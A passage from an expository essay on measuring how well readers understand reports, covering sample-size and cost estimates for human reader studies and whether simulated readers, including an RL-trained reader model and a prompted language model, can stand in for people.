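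The other versions help explain the result. If residents' scores on B rise from 5 to 8 when the evaluator adds links, B probably contained the right information but was missing the connections between its points. If the links make no difference but the briefing does, residents lacked background they needed to understand B. If residents need both, their scores should rise much more with the two together than with either alone.

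### What it would cost

A common rule of thumb gives the number of readers needed per report in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of readers' scores and *δ* is the difference to detect. If scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 questions, detecting the engineers' difference of 1.5 takes 16 × 6.25/2.25, or about 45 readers for each report in each group. Two reports and two groups therefore require 180 readers. If each reader spends twenty minutes reading 5,000 words and twenty on the tests, the total is 120 hours. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many readers.

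The council wants to know which model is better, and those 120 hours would only compare two reports, so it would learn more by spreading readers across topics. With 20 prompts, two models and five readers from each group per report, the 400 readings would take about 267 hours. Linked versions and briefings would add to that, as would writing 20 sets of questions. The total would still be far less than the 1,000 hours needed for three people to read each of a thousand reports. The drawback is that five readers from each group are too few to judge any single report precisely.

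Smaller studies are possible when the texts are short. The 21 laypeople who rated the radiology reports took a median of 64.5 minutes to complete the questionnaire, so together they spent roughly twenty hours.

Huynh and McNamara argue that studies with human readers are too slow and expensive for systems that continually adapt texts to students. They are right that nobody can run a comprehension test on every adapted text, but a developer could run one occasionally to check whether the automated index predicts what students understand. Such a test would do more to justify the index than another 320 adaptations not tested with readers.

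### Can simulated readers replace people?

Bai and colleagues built a simulated reader. They trained it by reinforcement learning to choose which letters, words and sentences to look at, with rewards for comprehension and a small penalty for each eye movement. It can't remember everything, so it keeps the statements most relevant to what it has already read. It stores a statement only if its relevance passes a threshold, which represents prior knowledge and is higher for a reader who knows less.

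They compared its recall with data from McNamara and colleagues' 1996 study:

| Condition | Recall, people | Recall, simulated reader |
|---|---|---|
| High prior knowledge | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Low prior knowledge | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| More cohesive text | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Less cohesive text | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The averages are close, though the program somewhat exaggerates both effects. They are separate averages for knowledge and cohesion, so they don't show whether the program would reproduce cases where the better version depends on the reader.

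A single threshold is also a crude model of what a reader knows. It can represent someone who knows more or less in general, but not someone who knows American weddings and has never been to an Indian one. An evaluator could get the right ranking for each group of readers by setting a different threshold for each of Steffensen's letters, but the evaluator's choice of thresholds would then determine the ranking.

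Prompting a language model to respond as a reader is simpler. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini read stories in segments and rate their suspense or humour from 0 to 100. They used the model to compare ways of generating stories because people disagreed so much that a reliable human comparison would have cost too much. To check the model's ratings, they showed people pairs of continuations that it had scored more than 20 points apart and asked which was closer to the human-written continuation in suspense or humour. The majority of five people agreed with the model on 82.5 per cent of the suspense pairs and 72.2 per cent of the humour pairs. In a separate comparison with people's ratings, differences of less than 10 points were a poor guide to which passage people would rate higher.

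A simulated reader like this could pick out large differences and leave close pairs to people. Even when the predicted difference was large, the five people split three to two on 28 per cent of the suspense pairs and 34 per cent of the humour pairs. Some of those splits may be random, but some may come from real differences between readers, which a simulation of one typical reader would miss.

Comprehension is harder to simulate than suspense, because the simulated reader must fail to understand the same things a real reader would. Telling a model to answer as a resident who knows nothing about hydrology doesn't remove what it has learned about hydrology. It may make mistakes to fit the role, but these may differ from the mistakes residents make.

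The council could test this with the answers it has already collected from people. Simulated residents should miss the same questions as real residents, not just the same number, and should improve by about as much when they get the briefing or the added links. If they passed on a range of reports, the council would have a reason to use them for similar reports and readers. Until then, they are more useful for trying out the questions, since a question that a model can answer without the report probably needs rewriting before any engineer or resident sees it.
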